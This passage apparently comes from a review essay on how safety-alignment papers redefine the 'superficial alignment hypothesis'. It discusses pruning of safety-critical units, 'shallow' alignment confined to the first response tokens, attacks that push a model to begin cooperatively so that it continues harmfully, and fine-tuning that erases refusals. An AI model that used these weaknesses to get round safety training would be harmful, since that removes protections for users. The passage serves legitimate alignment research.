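"Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis" uses "superficial" mostly to mean that safety alignment is a simple task that needs few parts of the network. The researchers removed units from tuned models and recorded which abilities suffered. Only 1.3–1.4% of units mattered for safety alone. Freezing the 7.5% of components they identified as safety-critical preserved most of a model's refusals when they tuned it further on other tasks. In LLaMA-7B, they could also teach safety without the usual loss of general ability by training only the 20% of units that had seemed redundant,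 though they tried this only with supervised fine-tuning.

Other authors have since cited this work as support for the original hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues list it among the evidence that adapting a model requires changing few parameters, and Huang and colleagues write that it further supports the view that tuning alters style. The first use is reasonable, but the second is doubtful because choosing whether to help with a harmful request is not a matter of style, and a large change in behaviour can depend on a small number of units.

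The wording of the new hypothesis has changed too. Li and Kim posted the first version of *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* in October 2024. An overview on their project page still has safety alignment that "should teach" the model to choose the right direction, but the formal statement further down the page and the paper's ICLR 2026 abstract both use "teaches". The newer wording describes what safety tuning does, so the probing experiment can test it, whereas "should teach" is advice to developers, which no experiment on existing models could refute.

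Li and Kim then extend the idea to attacks meant to talk a model out of refusing. In this version, safety tuning should teach the model to re-evaluate its choice at every step of an answer. They call this the Safety Alignment Hypothesis and abbreviate it SAH, which other authors use for the superficial alignment hypothesis. They add that if such attacks could be solved within this theory, the word "superficial" might no longer be necessary.

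### "Superficial" as a fault

Zhou and colleagues saw it as good news that alignment might be superficial, because a developer with a strong base model would need little data to align it. In safety research, "superficial" has come to describe a defect. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, report that existing methods often "operate superficially" and leave models open to attack. They attribute this to the assumption that a model will infer during tuning that it is supposed to reason about safety.

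*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tests a similar idea, that "existing safety alignment is often superficial", meaning that refusals don't depend on reasoning about why a request is harmful. Switching off the neurons that a model needed most for reasoning made its reasoning significantly worse but hardly changed its refusals, which the paper takes as support for the hypothesis. The result doesn't show whether the model learned to refuse in pretraining or in tuning.

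*SAFER* (2025) departs furthest from the original. It cites Zhou and colleagues but uses the name "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" for the observation that a model may go on to give a harmful answer once someone has made it begin cooperatively. This describes how safety training fails, whereas Zhou and colleagues made a conjecture about what tuning teaches. Training a model to resist such openings would solve the problem for that model without showing whether the original hypothesis is true.

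*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) studied the same weakness and called it "shallow safety alignment", meaning that tuning changes a base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a response, enough to start a basic refusal. In one of its case studies, just making refusal openings more likely in an untuned model made it about as safe as a tuned one. The paper describes the superficial alignment hypothesis only as related. That is accurate, because the weak version would lead us to expect tuning to act on opening words, but the worry about attacks is new.

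Whether shallow safety is bad also depends on how it is used. Chen and colleagues stored the "superficial" part of safety tuning separately and attached it to a model after later tuning had damaged its refusals. This restored 88% of the effect without lowering the model's MMLU score. They saw the ability to detach safety and put it back as an advantage.

Huang and colleagues reframe the question as how easily training can undo alignment. They trained base models to answer safely, then trained them on unsafe answers. The models quickly returned to their original behaviour, however long the safety training had lasted. But models with longer safety training relearned safe behaviour faster, so it had left a trace that their answers no longer showed. An easily reversed change can therefore go deeper than it looks, and reversibility is another property that the original hypothesis doesn't mention.

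### Who announces the change?

Four groups say explicitly that they depart from Zhou and colleagues. Vergara-Browne and colleagues quote the original in full and present their own definition as new. They explain in a footnote that they describe models as "adapted" to a task instead of "aligned", but keep "alignment" in the hypothesis's name for historical reasons. Chen and colleagues introduce "superficial knowledge" to formalize a vague idea. Li and Kim list three differences between their hypothesis and the original. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* uses a different term.

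Lambert quotes the definition and the corollary in full, so readers can compare them with his own theory, but he also calls the hypothesis another name for that theory. Raghavendra and colleagues present their stricter list as the hypothesis's own claims. Huang and colleagues, Misra and colleagues, *SAFER* and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* all attribute their versions to Zhou and colleagues without mentioning any difference from the original.

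Redefining the hypothesis under the same name can cause confusion, even when the change is announced. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues report "evidence in favour of the superficial alignment hypothesis", they mean their own definition, but someone who reads only that sentence will probably think of the original.

### How much does the rewording matter?

Most of this has a charitable explanation. The original definition makes two claims in 26 words, and the corollary adds a third. An author who has one sentence for it in a related-work section has to leave something out, and will naturally keep the part relevant to their own topic. Zhou and colleagues also worded the idea in four ways, one of which mentions only knowledge, so authors who quote different parts of their paper can disagree without misreading it.

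A change in wording doesn't prove intent. Raghavendra and colleagues kept "almost all" in their abstract, where most readers would see it, so "entirely" in their list was more likely shorthand than an attempt to make the hypothesis look weak. Some changes are improvements because they give researchers a definition they can test.

Some of the later papers' arguments depend on how they reworded the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues' argument works with the original wording, because their mathematics describes how the probability of an acceptable answer changes during tuning and doesn't depend on where capabilities come from. Most of Lin and colleagues' argument also holds, as long as their conclusion is limited to ordinary questions. With the original wording, Raghavendra and colleagues' result about mathematics still stands, but their refutation of the claim about knowledge does not. The argument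 about safety judges in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* fails with either wording, because its evidence is about something else.
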